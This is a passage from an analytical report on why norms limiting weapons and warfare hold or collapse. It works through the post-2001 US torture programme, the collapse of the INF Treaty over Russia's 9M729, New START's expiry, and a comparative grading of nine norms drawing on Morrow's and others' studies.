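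Schmidt and Sikkink tested the effect abroad, using leaked American diplomatic cables and a database that scores each government's use of torture from 0 to 2. The world average had been roughly flat since 2000. They then looked separately at 40 countries that had helped the CIA by seizing prisoners, hosting secret prisons or torturing on its behalf. Before 2001 these countries tortured about as much as the others, but afterwards they tortured more. Torture did not increase in the democracies among them.

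Closer monitoring of the CIA's partners might have produced the same pattern. Schmidt and Sikkink doubt this because European countries received much of the scrutiny, while almost all the increase in 2006 and 2007 came from outside Europe. Their comparison still cannot rule out the possibility that governments that agreed to help the CIA faced armed groups of their own and would have tortured more anyway. The cables do show that some governments found the American example convenient. When an American official complained about abuses in The Gambia, the speaker of its parliament compared his country's policies to those at Guantánamo.

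Other governments resisted, often because they feared their own courts. The Netherlands delayed sending troops to Afghanistan by almost two and a half years because it worried that captives might end up at Guantánamo. An Italian court convicted 23 Americans in their absence of kidnapping a man in Milan whom Egypt then tortured, and the European Court of Human Rights ordered Poland to pay two of the CIA's prisoners $250,000. No state withdrew from the convention or defended torture in principle. China, Iran and Syria accused the United States of hypocrisy, which presupposes that torture is wrong. They gave up nothing by doing so, however, and Syria's own record was getting worse.

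### What Congress and later presidents restored

Congress and the Supreme Court began to restore the norm against torture while Bush was still president. In 2005 Congress banned cruel treatment of anyone in American custody and limited military interrogators to the methods in the Army Field Manual. The same law gave a defence against prosecution to officials who had relied on the earlier legal advice. In 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that the Geneva Conventions' minimum protections did apply to al-Qaeda prisoners. Bush acknowledged the secret prisons that September, but in 2008 he vetoed a bill that would have limited the CIA to the manual's methods as well.

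President Barack Obama imposed that limit by executive order in January 2009. He also told the CIA to close its prisons and barred officials from relying on the Bush administration's legal opinions on interrogation. Feinstein warned in 2014 that a later president could undo all this "with the stroke of a pen". In November 2015 Congress therefore wrote the field manual limit into law for anyone the United States holds in an armed conflict, and required the government to give the Red Cross access to them.

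The 2015 law sets a much clearer limit than the convention. An interrogator only has to check whether the manual lists a method, not judge whether the pain it causes is severe. The manual still has weaknesses, since an appendix lets interrogators isolate some prisoners and limit them to four hours of sleep a night. But a lawyer would find it much harder to argue that the manual permits waterboarding than that the convention does.

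Donald Trump promised during his 2016 campaign to bring back methods "a hell of a lot worse than waterboarding", and his staff drafted an order to revive Bush's policies. He did not carry out these plans in the first years of his presidency. Schmidt and Sikkink attribute this to opposition from the armed forces and his defence secretary, Jim Mattis. But in 2018 Trump appointed Gina Haspel, who had overseen torture at a secret prison, to lead the CIA.

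In 2026 the 2015 law remains the main obstacle to a new programme, but the government has done little to address the old one. American prosecutors never charged anyone over the interrogations in the CIA's secret prisons or the destruction of the tapes. A court convicted a CIA contractor, David Passaro, in 2006 for beating a prisoner at an American base in Afghanistan, but that case fell outside the programme. The Nation (2026) criticises American courts for shielding national security officials from review and giving victims almost no chance to confront those responsible. Orpett (2026), in *9/11's Legacy of Torture*, writes that the country has still not dealt with the law that made the programme possible, and that young Americans cannot remember when such conduct was shocking. The programme also continues to damage the government's own cases. Rosenberg (2026), in *Guantanamo Dispatch*, reports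 that a military judge threw out the confessions of Mustafa al-Hawsawi, who faces the death penalty for the September attacks and whom the CIA had held in secret.

### Whether the norm collapsed

In the United States, the norm against torture collapsed for several years. Lawyers approved the violations, cabinet members knew of them, and officers repeated them until late 2007. Torture was government policy even though the CIA held few prisoners.

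"Collapse" fits less well worldwide, because many countries had never followed the norm in practice. Amnesty International reported in 2014 that 141 countries practised torture. American policy changed behaviour mostly among governments that worked with the CIA and had weak courts. "Death" would be wrong even for the United States, because Congress later adopted a clearer rule than the one the Bush administration had broken.

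The stigma against torture has recovered less than the law. In 2002 officials wanted written legal approval partly because they feared prosecution. An official given a similar order today would find the law clearer but also know that nobody went to prison for the CIA programme.

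## Medium-range missiles: the end of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the United States and the Soviet Union from having ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. This numerical limit left less to argue about than the ban on torture, which American lawyers weakened by arguing about how much pain counts as severe. The two sides destroyed the missiles they had declared and inspected each other for 13 years. The treaty still ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of secretly building a new missile of the banned kind.

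### What the two sides gave up

The treaty grew out of a crisis over the Soviet SS-20, a missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach most of western Europe but not the United States. European leaders wondered whether an American president would risk New York to defend Bonn. In December 1979 NATO decided both to station 572 American missiles in Europe and to offer the Soviet Union talks. In October 1983, shortly before the first missiles arrived, nearly three million people protested across Europe, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Soviet negotiators walked out that year but returned in 1985. Two years later Mikhail Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban much like the one President Ronald Reagan had proposed in 1981, when few people expected Moscow to agree.

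The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Earlier arms treaties between them had relied almost entirely on satellites and other remote sensors for verification. The INF Treaty also let inspectors visit declared bases and storage sites at short notice and watch the gates of one missile factory in each country. As the treaty provided, these inspections ended in May 2001, ten years after the two sides finished destroying the missiles.

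Both countries kept good substitutes for the banned missiles. The treaty did not cover missiles on ships, submarines or aircraft, and in 1988 the American defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, told the Senate that either country could aim its longest-range missiles at the same targets.

### The 9M729

In July 2014 the State Department publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, a weapon that flies like a small pilotless aircraft. American officials later identified it as the 9M729. Russia apparently began deploying it in December 2016.

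The range of a cruise missile is hard for outsiders to establish. A ballistic missile follows a predictable arc once its engines stop, so the treaty defined its range as the farthest it had flown in tests. Because a cruise missile can change direction or come down with fuel left, the treaty defined its range as the farthest it could fly, in its standard design, before the fuel ran out. One flight is seldom enough to establish that distance, so analysts also have to estimate the missile's weight and how much fuel it holds.

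An exception in the treaty made the problem worse by allowing both countries to test sea-launched and air-launched missiles of any range from a fixed launcher on land. The 2018 US statement *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* says that Russia exploited this by first firing the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, then firing it from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Either kind of test could look legal by itself. The two together showed that Russia had a banned weapon if the same missile was used in both, which the public had no way to check.

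American intelligence agencies also took years to reach this conclusion. They noticed the tests in 2008, but Rose Gottemoeller, who handled the dispute at the State Department, told Congress that the agencies at first had no reason to think the missile was for use on land. The United States did not raise the matter with Russia until 2013.

The United States never published the flight data. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, points out that nobody can verify the American claim using only unclassified information. The secrecy protected intelligence sources, but the Arms Control Association's *Russia Must Immediately Resolve INF Treaty Noncompliance Issue* complained that it made it easier for Russia to deny the charge and harder for American allies to apply pressure. As late as October 2018, NATO's secretary general would say only that a violation was "the most plausible assessment".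 NATO foreign ministers endorsed the charge outright two months later.

### Russia's denials and counter-charges

Russia did not acknowledge that the missile existed until the United States published its name in late 2017. Russia then said that the 9M729 could fly only 480 kilometres, ten less than the older 9M728. In January 2019 it showed foreign officers and journalists the missile's canister, which was about half a metre longer than the 9M728's. Russian officers said the extra length held a larger warhead and a new guidance system. American and NATO officials stayed away, arguing that nobody could judge a missile's range from its canister.

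At the briefing, a Russian general said that all tests of ground-launched missiles at the site from 2008 to 2014 had stayed below the treaty's limit. In *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile*, Podvig (2019) argued that the briefing deserved a better answer, and that if American intelligence knew of longer flights, Washington should say plainly that the general was wrong. He also noted that the general's list left out naval missiles, so it was unclear whether the statement covered every relevant test. Russia had refused to answer American questions about the flights from the fixed launcher.

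Russia also accused the United States of violating the treaty with the target rockets it used in missile defence tests, its armed drones, and the Mk-41 launchers at its missile defence site in Romania. The complaint about target rockets was the weakest, because the rockets had never carried warheads and the treaty allowed such research. The treaty defined a cruise missile as an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by aerodynamic lift, which also describes an armed drone fairly well. The United States replied that a drone carries weapons and returns, whereas a missile is itself the weapon. This distinction is sensible, but the negotiators did not include it in the 1987 text.

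The complaint about the Mk-41 had more substance. On ships, the same type of launcher fires Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can fly much farther than 500 kilometres. American officials said the version in Romania lacked the software and equipment to fire them. Nothing in the treaty required the two versions to look different, so Russia had to take the Americans' word for this. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a Mk-41 on land. The test shows that Russia was worrying about a real possibility, though it does not prove that the launchers in Romania could have done the same.

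The United States and Russia met in Geneva in January 2019. Russia reportedly offered to demonstrate the 9M729 if the United States did the same for its launchers in Romania. The United States rejected the offer, demanded that Russia destroy the missile, and gave formal notice of withdrawal on 2 February. Russia's foreign ministry later said that it could not destroy missiles that Washington had declared illegal "without any reason" (The Moscow Times, 2019). The United States left the treaty on 2 August.

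### Why the treaty became less attractive

The treaty bound only the United States and the successors of the Soviet Union. China, India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea built missiles in the banned ranges, and most of these countries are close to Russia. In 2007 the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart, Robert Gates, that Russia wanted to leave the treaty to counter some of these countries' missiles. That year Russia proposed at the UN that the ban be opened to every country. The United States supported the idea, but no other state with such missiles agreed to give them up.

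American officials had a similar complaint about China. When President Trump announced in October 2018 that he would withdraw from the treaty, he cited Chinese missiles as well as Russian cheating. Supporters of withdrawal wanted to place missiles in allied countries such as Japan and the Philippines, because air bases in the region were vulnerable and the navy had too many other tasks. Critics replied that ships and aircraft could already reach the same targets without violating the treaty.

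Better accuracy had also made these missiles more useful with conventional warheads. Coats believed Russia wanted a cheap weapon that could survive an attack and hit European ports, bases and factories without using up its naval missiles. The defence secretary, Jim Mattis, had said in 2017 that the violation would give Russia no significant military advantage. Russian planners evidently disagreed, since they took the risk of violating the treaty.

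The end of inspections probably made cheating easier. Coats dated the start of the 9M729 programme to the mid-2000s, only a few years after the inspectors left. But inspectors had never had the right to go anywhere they liked, and they might not have found a new cruise missile at a design bureau. Their return would have helped more once Russia had deployed the missile. Even then, the launcher could have caused problems, because the treaty banned every launcher of a type that had fired a forbidden missile. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert quoted in The Moscow Times (2017), warned of a "treaty compliance nightmare" if the new missile used the same launchers as Russia's legal Iskander missiles.

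### Cheating or loss of interest

The simplest account of the treaty's end is that Russia cheated and the United States eventually refused to comply alone. There is good evidence for this account. Washington spent more than five years asking Russia to return to compliance, and it started research on a comparable missile only in late 2017. Russia could have left openly on six months' notice, but that would have freed the United States as well. Coats thought Moscow wanted to keep the Americans bound while it built up its own force.

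An older dispute suggests that cheating alone need not end a treaty. In 1983 the United States discovered a Soviet radar that violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. The Soviet Union insisted for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space. It stopped construction in 1987, admitted the violation in 1989 and began dismantling the radar in 1990. The treaty survived because both governments still wanted it. It ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew to build missile defences, although there was no comparable Russian violation.

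Neither government was willing to concede much to save the INF Treaty. Russia would not give up the missile, and the United States would not discuss anything less than its destruction. But Russia was more responsible for the collapse, because it lost interest in the treaty roughly a decade before the United States did and then broke the rules. The violation strengthened the position of Americans who already wanted missiles for use against China. Without it, they would have had to persuade NATO allies who still valued the treaty, and they might well have failed.

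### Deployments since 2019

After the treaty ended, President Vladimir Putin declared a moratorium under which Russia would not deploy medium-range missiles in any region until American ones arrived there. NATO dismissed the offer because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. In 2020 Putin suggested mutual inspections in Kaliningrad, Romania and Poland. In January 2022 Washington said it was willing to discuss limits, but the invasion of Ukraine ended those talks.

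Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, reports that Russia abandoned the moratorium on 4 August 2025. Russia blamed American deployments, especially of Typhon, a mobile army launcher derived from the Mk-41 that the United States had taken to the Philippines in 2024 and to Australia in 2025. But Russia had already used a missile of this class in combat in November 2024, when it hit Dnipro with the Oreshnik, a ballistic missile with six warheads. According to Mukhina (2026), in *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times*, Russia had fired it at Ukraine three times by September 2026, most recently at Bila Tserkva in May. Ukrainian intelligence says that units equipped with the missile are now in Belarus.

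Terajima (2026) notes in *Units of Russian missile brigade equipped with Oreshniks deployed in Belarus* that the Oreshnik is probably a modified Rubezh (RS-26). The Rubezh flew 5,800 kilometres in a 2012 test, just beyond the treaty's upper limit, and later flew only about 2,050. Because the treaty classified missiles by their longest flight, Russia could call the Rubezh an intercontinental missile. American negotiators had admitted in 1988 that the rules allowed this, and the United States never formally declared the missile a violation.

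Ukraine says that Russia has also fired the 9M729. The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* (2025) reports that Ukraine counted two launches in 2022 and 23 between late August and October 2025. A Ukrainian official told Reuters that one of the missiles flew more than 1,200 kilometres. If so, Russia's claimed maximum range of 480 kilometres was false.

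The United States has moved quickly too. On 5 May 2026, its soldiers in the Philippines fired a Tomahawk from a Typhon launcher at a target about 600 kilometres away (Chavez 2026, *US Army fires Tomahawk missile from new Typhon launcher during Philippines drill*). The United States had designed another weapon, the Precision Strike Missile, with a maximum range of 499 kilometres. After the treaty ended, it tested the missile beyond that distance, and in March 2026 it used the missile against Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *New U.S. Short-Range Missile Fired Against Iran*.

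Deployment in Europe has been slower. In 2024 the Biden administration promised to station Typhon in Germany until European countries had their own missiles. Höller (2026) reports in *German defense minister laments long-range strike 'gap' caused by planned US drawdown* that the Trump administration has effectively shelved that plan. Germany wants to buy the launchers itself, and the United States agrees in principle. But Sprenger (2026) writes in *Germany, US to expand shared production of Patriot interceptors, strike missiles* that manufacturing will take longer than Germany would like.

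### The expiry of New START

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Both countries had met the limits by February 2018. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, which ended the exchange of data, but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year, but Trump rejected the offer and called for a new treaty.

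The disagreement over a replacement resembles the one over medium-range missiles. In both cases, a limit that suited two rivals became harder to defend as other countries' forces started to matter. The United States wants to include China, whose arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to 600, according to *The Unravelling of the Global Nuclear Order*, an analysis from the Indian defence institute IDSA. Russia wants to include Britain and France.

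### Was there a norm beyond the contract?

There is little sign that other countries felt pressure to give up medium-range missiles, which suggests that no wider norm against them existed. In 2014 a Russian deputy defence minister said that almost 30 countries had such missiles. Governments objected to particular owners, such as North Korea, but rarely to the whole class of missile. Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Sweden are now developing long-range missiles together, and Britain and Germany are working on one that would fly more than 2,000 kilometres. By contrast, the United States never joined the Mine Ban Treaty but has at times adopted most of its rules.

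Russia hid its missile and still denies breaking the treaty. In the dispute over nuclear testing, similar concealment would suggest that a government feared condemnation. Here, the treaty's role as a contract explains the concealment just as well, since an open violation would have released the United States from its own obligations. The treaty's limits were also as arbitrary as New START's ceiling of 1,550 warheads, and had little moral meaning. Few people would find a missile more repugnant because it flew 501 kilometres instead of 499, or because it was launched from a truck instead of a ship.

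The protesters of 1983 felt revulsion at nuclear missiles near their homes, not at missiles of a particular range. Some of that revulsion may still influence Western policy. In June 2019 NATO's defence ministers said they had no intention of placing new land-based nuclear missiles in Europe, and the Pentagon said it was considering only conventional versions of its new missiles. Russia has not accepted a similar restriction, and both the Oreshnik and the 9M729 can carry nuclear warheads.

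## Which features separate the norms that held from those that fell

Of nine limits on weapons and the use of force that major powers have tried to keep since the 1930s, four held and five collapsed. The table below grades each on the seven features that might make a norm last. The grades describe how leaders saw the norm before they kept or broke it, as far as the evidence allows. A high grade should help a norm last, except under military value, where it means leaders expected to gain a lot from breaking it.

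The rows on landmines and torture cover only the United States, because other countries' conduct varied too much for a single grade. The row on gas covers armies that could retaliate against each other.

| Norm | Bright line | Visibility | Military value | Substitute | Reciprocity | Stigma | Organisational fit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use since 1945 | High | High | Medium | High | Medium | High | Medium | Held |
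| Nuclear tests, 1958–61 | Medium | Medium | High | Low | High | High | Low | Collapsed |
| Nuclear tests since the 1990s | Medium | High | Medium | High | High | High | High | Held |
| Antipersonnel mines, 1992–2022 | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Held |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships | High | High | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Collapsed |
| City bombing | Low | High | High | Low | High | Medium | Low | Collapsed |
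| Poison gas in the Second World War | High | High | Medium | High | High | High | High | Held |
| Torture after 2001 | Low | Low | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Collapsed |
| Medium-range missiles | Medium | Medium | High | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Collapsed |

Several of these grades are open to argument:

- **Nuclear use.** The military value is medium because nuclear weapons suited few targets in Korea, Vietnam or Iraq but might destroy a deep bunker that nothing else can reach. Organisational fit was low in the 1950s, when the US Air Force planned around the bomb, and much better by 1991, when General Powell thought it useless on the battlefield.
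- **Nuclear tests.** Everyone recognises a large explosion, but governments disagree about tiny ones, so the line gets a medium grade in both periods. Visibility is high today because the monitoring network would catch any test big enough to develop a new strategic weapon. The value of testing is now low for the United States and higher for China.
- **Poison gas.** It was a nuisance to an advancing army but would have been very useful to the Germans defending Omaha Beach.
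- **Torture.** Interrogators could have relied on ordinary questioning, but the officials who approved the CIA programme did not trust it to work fast enough.
- **Medium-range missiles.** The high value rests on the Russian defence minister's statement in 2007 that Russia wanted to leave the treaty. Reciprocity is medium because the United States could build the same missile, but Russian secrecy delayed its response by years.

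### Counting the correct predictions

A high grade on a feature counts as a prediction that the norm held, and a low grade as a prediction that it collapsed. For military value, the scoring is reversed. A medium grade counts as no prediction.

| Feature | Right | Wrong | No prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Substitute | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Organisational fit | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Bright line | 5 | 1 | 3 |
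| Stigma | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Visibility | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Reciprocity | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Military value best separates the norms that held from those that fell, but its lead depends on one rating. If the substitutes for medium-range missiles were rated only medium, military value would tie with the next-best feature. Reciprocity gets four cases right and three wrong, which is little better than chance.

### Why the clear and visible submarine rule failed

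The submarine rule is the only case where bright lines gave the wrong prediction, and one of two where visibility did. *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, Posner's short review of a book on the laws of war, describes the kind of situation this rule was in. Retaliation protects a rule if it would hurt a violator more than the violation helps. But when a rule puts one side at a disadvantage, that side may gain by breaking it even if the enemy then breaks it too. Germany was in this position because it relied far less on merchant shipping than Britain did.

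City bombing is the other case that visibility predicts wrongly. The bombing was easy to see, but governments disputed which raids had broken the limit. Seeing an act is therefore not always enough to establish that it was a violation. This difficulty is also part of why reciprocity predicts the case wrongly.

American restraint on mines is an exception in the opposite direction. It lasted even though US enemies did not reciprocate, probably because American forces had little use for mines outside Korea.

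Medium-range missiles are the one case where the norm collapsed despite good substitutes. Russia could hit the same targets from ships and aircraft, but this cost more, and the missile limit did not apply to its neighbours. Even a good substitute may not satisfy a government that thinks the limit is unfair.

Stigma did not stop the Soviet Union from resuming nuclear tests in 1961 or the United States from torturing prisoners after 2001. In both cases it affected how governments broke the norm more than whether they did. The Soviet Union blamed French tests and Western threats, and the United States held its prisoners in secret and denied that it tortured them.

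### Whether a combination does better

A more demanding theory is that a norm lasts if its line is clear and visible and violations either have little value or have a good substitute. If medium grades for clarity and visibility are enough, this theory gets eight of the nine outcomes right and misses only medium-range missiles. If both grades must be high, it gets seven right, wrongly predicting that the present test pause and American restraint on mines would collapse.

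The military value of violating a norm is, by itself, a better predictor of whether the norm held than either version of the theory. Every norm whose violation had high military value collapsed, and every norm whose violation had medium or low value held. Adding clarity and visibility does not improve the prediction.

Clarity may still matter. The two norms with the vaguest lines, on city bombing and torture, were also norms that leaders badly wanted to break, so we cannot tell from their collapse whether the vagueness or the motive mattered more. To separate the two, we would need a vague norm that nobody had much reason to violate, and the table has none.

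### What changed when a norm grew stronger or weaker

Any two wars or treaties differ in too many ways to make a good comparison. Following one norm over time is more informative because much about it stays the same.

The two pauses in nuclear testing are the best example. Both depended on each power's promise to stop as long as its rivals did, but the leading powers could replace tests with simulations only during the second.

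Simulation cannot fully explain why the second pause in testing lasted, because the Cold War had also ended and detection had improved. Nor did it start the pause, since the American simulation programme began a year after the last American test. It more likely helped the pause survive the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and the Senate's rejection of the test ban treaty in 1999. The evidence from France is more direct, since France broke its own pause in 1995 partly to collect data for simulations and stopped testing permanently once it had the data.

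Simulation has helped less in the current dispute over nuclear testing. President Trump justified his 2025 order by pointing to other countries' testing, not to any need at the American laboratories. A government with no technical reason to test may still want to if it suspects its rivals of cheating, so being able to detect violations matters even when a violation has little military value.

The legal line on landmines was the same before and after 2022, but the five governments that left the Mine Ban Treaty came to think that Russia was more dangerous and that mines might be more useful. This change was clearer among political leaders than among officers, so in a democracy what counts is how useful ministers think a weapon is.

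The American ban on torture went through a similar change much faster. The law did not change between August 2001 and August 2002, but officials had come to believe that harsh interrogation would save lives.

Among these cases, the later history of that ban is the best evidence for bright lines. After Congress wrote a list of permitted interrogation methods into law in 2015, Donald Trump did not keep his promise to bring back waterboarding. The clearer law probably helped, although the armed forces also opposed the idea.

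### Morrow's study of 20th-century wars

Nine cases are too few to rule out coincidence. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009), a draft of a later book, uses a much larger set. Morrow and his assistants examined every war between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991 and recorded how each side treated each of its enemies in nine areas of the law, including gas, aerial bombing, war at sea, prisoners and civilians. One case, for instance, is France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War.

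The researchers rated how serious and how frequent the violations were, and Morrow combined the ratings into four levels of compliance. He excluded declarations of war and cases without direct evidence, which left 947 cases. Compliance was full in 41 percent of them, high in 32 percent, low in 21 percent and absent in 6 percent.

Armies followed the rules on chemical and biological weapons best and the rules on treating civilians worst. Between them, from best to worst, were the rules on ceasefires, war at sea, aerial bombing, cultural property, the wounded and prisoners. Morrow explains this order by how easily individuals can break each rule. A soldier cannot use gas unless his commanders give it to him, but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. The enemy may not know whether the soldier had orders, and it may retaliate against a government that was trying to obey the rule. *When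 Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) and *Assessing Variation across Issues* (2014), a chapter of Morrow's finished book, report the same pattern.

Central control may therefore also help a norm last. It cannot explain much of the difference between the nine norms above, because governments controlled most of the weapons involved. It also gives no protection against a government that wants to break the rule. Compliance was low or absent in nearly three fifths of the cases where governments had decided on the violations, compared with a third of those where individual soldiers were responsible. All five collapses in the table resulted from decisions by top leaders.

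Morrow found more support for reciprocity than the nine cases provide. In over 90 percent of his comparisons, the two enemies' levels of compliance were the same or one step apart. After one side's first violation, the other had almost a five in six chance of committing one within five days. Morrow acknowledges that this timing alone does not prove retaliation. He also found little sign that armies answered one kind of violation with another, such as attacking civilians because the enemy had mistreated prisoners.

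The two results fit together if reciprocity works mainly when retaliation would hurt the violator. Morrow lists 17 cases in which a side committed serious violations early in a war, contrary to his statistical model's prediction. He judges that in at least 11 of them, the violator stood to gain even if the victim responded in kind. For instance, Ethiopia had too few aircraft to retaliate when Italy bombed its civilians in 1935.

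The American submarine campaign against Japan is on the same list, but Morrow does not count it among the 11. He thinks American supply ships in the Pacific were quite vulnerable but Japan did not use its submarines against them. If he is right, the submarine rule deserves a medium grade for reciprocity, which leaves reciprocity with three correct predictions instead of four.

First violations also tended to come early. The chance that a violation had occurred was about 15 percent by the end of a war's first month and passed 40 percent only after a year. A state that sees an advantage in breaking a rule has little reason to wait. The American navy, for example, ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan on 7 December 1941, the day the United States was attacked.

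Morrow partly disagrees with Scharre and Lamberth, who think a norm's legal status makes little difference. He found that enemies matched each other's conduct more closely when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies also complied better with rules they had ratified, and those that had not ratified a rule had the worst record of all. Bombing accounts for part of that poor record, since no treaty on it ever came into force and democracies carried out most of the large bombing campaigns.

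The draft study's findings about bright lines are inconsistent and rest on little evidence. One passage reports that legal clarity had little effect on how strongly armies responded to violations, but another concludes that armies responded more strongly to clear violations. When both sides had ratified a treaty, only ten cases involved violations of seriously disputed legality.

The record on gas also looks better than it should. In 79 of 102 pairs of enemies, neither side had any recorded use of chemical or biological weapons. Morrow counted this as compliance even for countries that had no such weapons, because he assumed they could have acquired them, but many of these governments may never have considered gas.

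In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of the finished book, Chilton praises the method but finds the tests hard to follow. He also doubts that the results will apply to future wars, because most wars are now fought within countries and almost every country has ratified the Geneva Conventions, so ratification no longer reveals much about which governments intend to obey them.

Chilton cites Germany's treatment of prisoners in the Second World War as the clearest illustration of Morrow's argument. About 4 percent of Western prisoners died in German camps, compared with 57 percent of Soviet prisoners. The Western powers had ratified the treaty on prisoners and the Soviet Union had not. Reciprocity may explain part of the gap in death rates, but Germany also regarded Slavs as racially inferior and was fighting a war of extermination in the east.

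### When monitoring reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why governments usually refuse inspections, even if visibility helps norms last. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. An arms limit needs enough openness to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it learns than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

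Their model also shows how visibility and military value interact. A government will keep a limit if the expected loss from exposure is at least as large as the expected gain from cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret weapons programme costs 1 unit a year and has a 10 percent chance of success each year. If the finished weapon is worth 20 units, the expected gain from a year of cheating is 1 unit (0.1 × 20 − 1). If the government would lose 5 units when exposed, the chance of exposure that year must be at least 20 percent to deter cheating.

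Success reveals the programme, so inspectors need only an 11 percent chance of detecting an unfinished one to reach the required 20 percent chance of exposure (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11 ≈ 0.2). If the weapon is worth 40 units, the expected gain rises to 3 and the required chance of exposure to 60 percent, so inspectors need a 56 percent chance of detecting an unfinished programme. Doubling the weapon's value makes the required chance of detection about five times as high. Monitoring that is good enough for one norm may therefore be useless for another, which helps to explain why visibility alone predicts so little.

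Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections because large ships took years to build and spies could see them under construction. They could not agree to limit aircraft because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers, and only inspectors could have monitored those factories. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few war supplies it had, which might have led France to stop believing Britain's promise to defend it.

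In Iraq after 1991, the office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also protected him from assassination. American intelligence had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. He therefore had reason to obstruct inspectors even after he had given up the weapons, and American officials took his obstruction as a sign of guilt.

The negotiations on medium-range missiles show that inspections can be designed to expose fewer secrets. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The final treaty limited factory monitoring to one site in each country. American engineers also devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the Soviet factory without revealing the details of permitted ones. Both sides accepted that some violations might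 go undetected.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three periods account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the cases were important, but not that fear of inspections caused all that spending, since Iraq, Britain and the superpowers had other reasons to arm. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that two rivals must want a deal before the details of monitoring can matter. The theory also explains how governments reach agreements better than it explains how long norms last; the norm against nuclear use, for example, needs no inspectors.

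### Three lists of what makes a weapons ban succeed

Legal and policy scholars have approached the same question by studying the weapons themselves. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, names six traits that affect whether states will accept limits on a weapon. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, names eight that make a ban more likely to succeed. She counts a ban as successful if states adopt it and use the weapon less. Scharre and Lamberth drew on both lists and grouped their own factors into desirability, which weighs a weapon's military value against its horror, and feasibility, which covers whether states can agree on a limit, obey it and check that others do.

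| Feature | Watts | Crootof | Scharre and Lamberth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright line | Not listed | Narrow ban with clear terms | Clarity about what is allowed |
| Visibility | Not listed | Not listed | Ability to verify compliance |
| Military value | Effectiveness; power to disrupt the military balance | Proven military usefulness | Military value |
| Substitute | Unique access to the enemy, as part of effectiveness | Whether the weapon is the only means to an end | Unique capability, as part of military value |
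| Reciprocity | Not listed | Not listed | Fear of reprisal |
| Stigma | Notoriety; wounds that doctors cannot easily treat | Needless suffering; harm to civilians; public campaigns | Perceived horror |
| Organisational fit | Wide deployment; novelty | Not listed | Ability to comply |
| Other factors | None | Earlier treaties; number and identity of supporting states | Number of states needed |

All three lists give military value a prominent place. Watts contrasts two weapons that cause terrible suffering. States readily banned weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, because the fragments made wounds harder to treat without helping anyone to win. They refused to ban incendiary weapons, which can reach soldiers inside bunkers, because armies did not want to lose that advantage. States agreed only to limit the use of incendiary weapons near civilians.

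The agreement among these three works is weaker evidence than it looks, because they draw on many of the same famous examples, such as crossbows, submarines, bombing and gas, and one of them builds on the other two. They also ask a somewhat different question. Watts explains why states accept legal limits, not why the limits last. He rightly describes nuclear weapons as highly resistant to regulation, yet the norm against using them has lasted for 81 years without a treaty binding the countries that own them.

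Both lawyers are cautious about their lists. Crootof writes that it would not be inaccurate to treat every successful ban as unique, the product of hard work and luck. Watts accepts that politics, religion, timing and even personalities may matter more than a weapon's traits. Rosert and Sauer, in *How not to stop the killer robots*, put more weight on campaigners' choices, which they argue have a major effect on whether a ban succeeds. They cite research showing that campaigns can win even against the interests of advanced military powers. The creation of the Mine Ban Treaty supports their view, but the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026 suggest that a good campaign cannot guarantee that a norm will last.

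### How far nine famous cases can be trusted

Any ranking based on nine cases could be an accident. If each prediction were a coin toss, a feature would have a 1 in 64 chance of making six correct predictions out of six. With seven such features, the chance that at least one would do so is about 10 percent (1 − (63/64)^7). The cases are also related, since three come from the same war and two concern the same tests.

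These cases are also famous, and people remember spectacular failures and surprising successes. Submarine warfare is the standard example of a rule that collapsed, but war at sea had the third-best record of the eight areas in Morrow's data. The law of war at sea would look much stronger in a survey of ordinary wars than it does in the two world wars.

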